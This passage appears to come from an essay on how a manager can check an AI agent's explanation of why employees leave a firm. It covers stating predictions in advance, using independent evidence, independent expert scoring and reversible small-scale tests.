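The manager can begin by turning parts of the question into predictions. If low pay is driving people out, those who left should have earned less than colleagues in similar jobs who stayed. If bad bosses are the cause, departures should cluster under a few of them, whatever their teams earn. The manager should ask the agent for these predictions, and for a result that would prove it wrong, before it looks at the pay records. Otherwise the agent can find an explanation to fit whatever the records contain. Chen and colleagues made their agents describe each method before seeing the results for this reason.

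The manager also needs evidence from sources that are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason, such as pay records, an anonymous survey and a conversation with someone who left two years ago. Three reports by the same agent on the same exit interviews are worth little more than one. The manager can list what each finding assumes and look for an assumption they all share, which here might be that people gave their real reasons for leaving. This won't reveal assumptions that nobody has thought of, so the manager should still be less confident than the number of findings would seem to justify.

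TASTE offers a useful procedure for cases where someone simply has to judge whether work is good. Two people who know the subject score the work separately and record how confident they are before they compare notes. This catches misreadings and shows which judgements are firm, but it won't correct a mistake that both people make.

Finally, the manager can limit how much depends on the answer. Raising pay in one department for six months costs less than raising it everywhere, and it tests the agent's explanation by showing whether fewer people leave. This works only if the firm can absorb a mistake and will notice it in time. Bowkis and colleagues fear that these conditions will not hold for the release of a very powerful model. The agent's report should not be enough on its own for a decision the firm could not reverse, such as closing a site because the agent concluded that nobody wants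 to work there.
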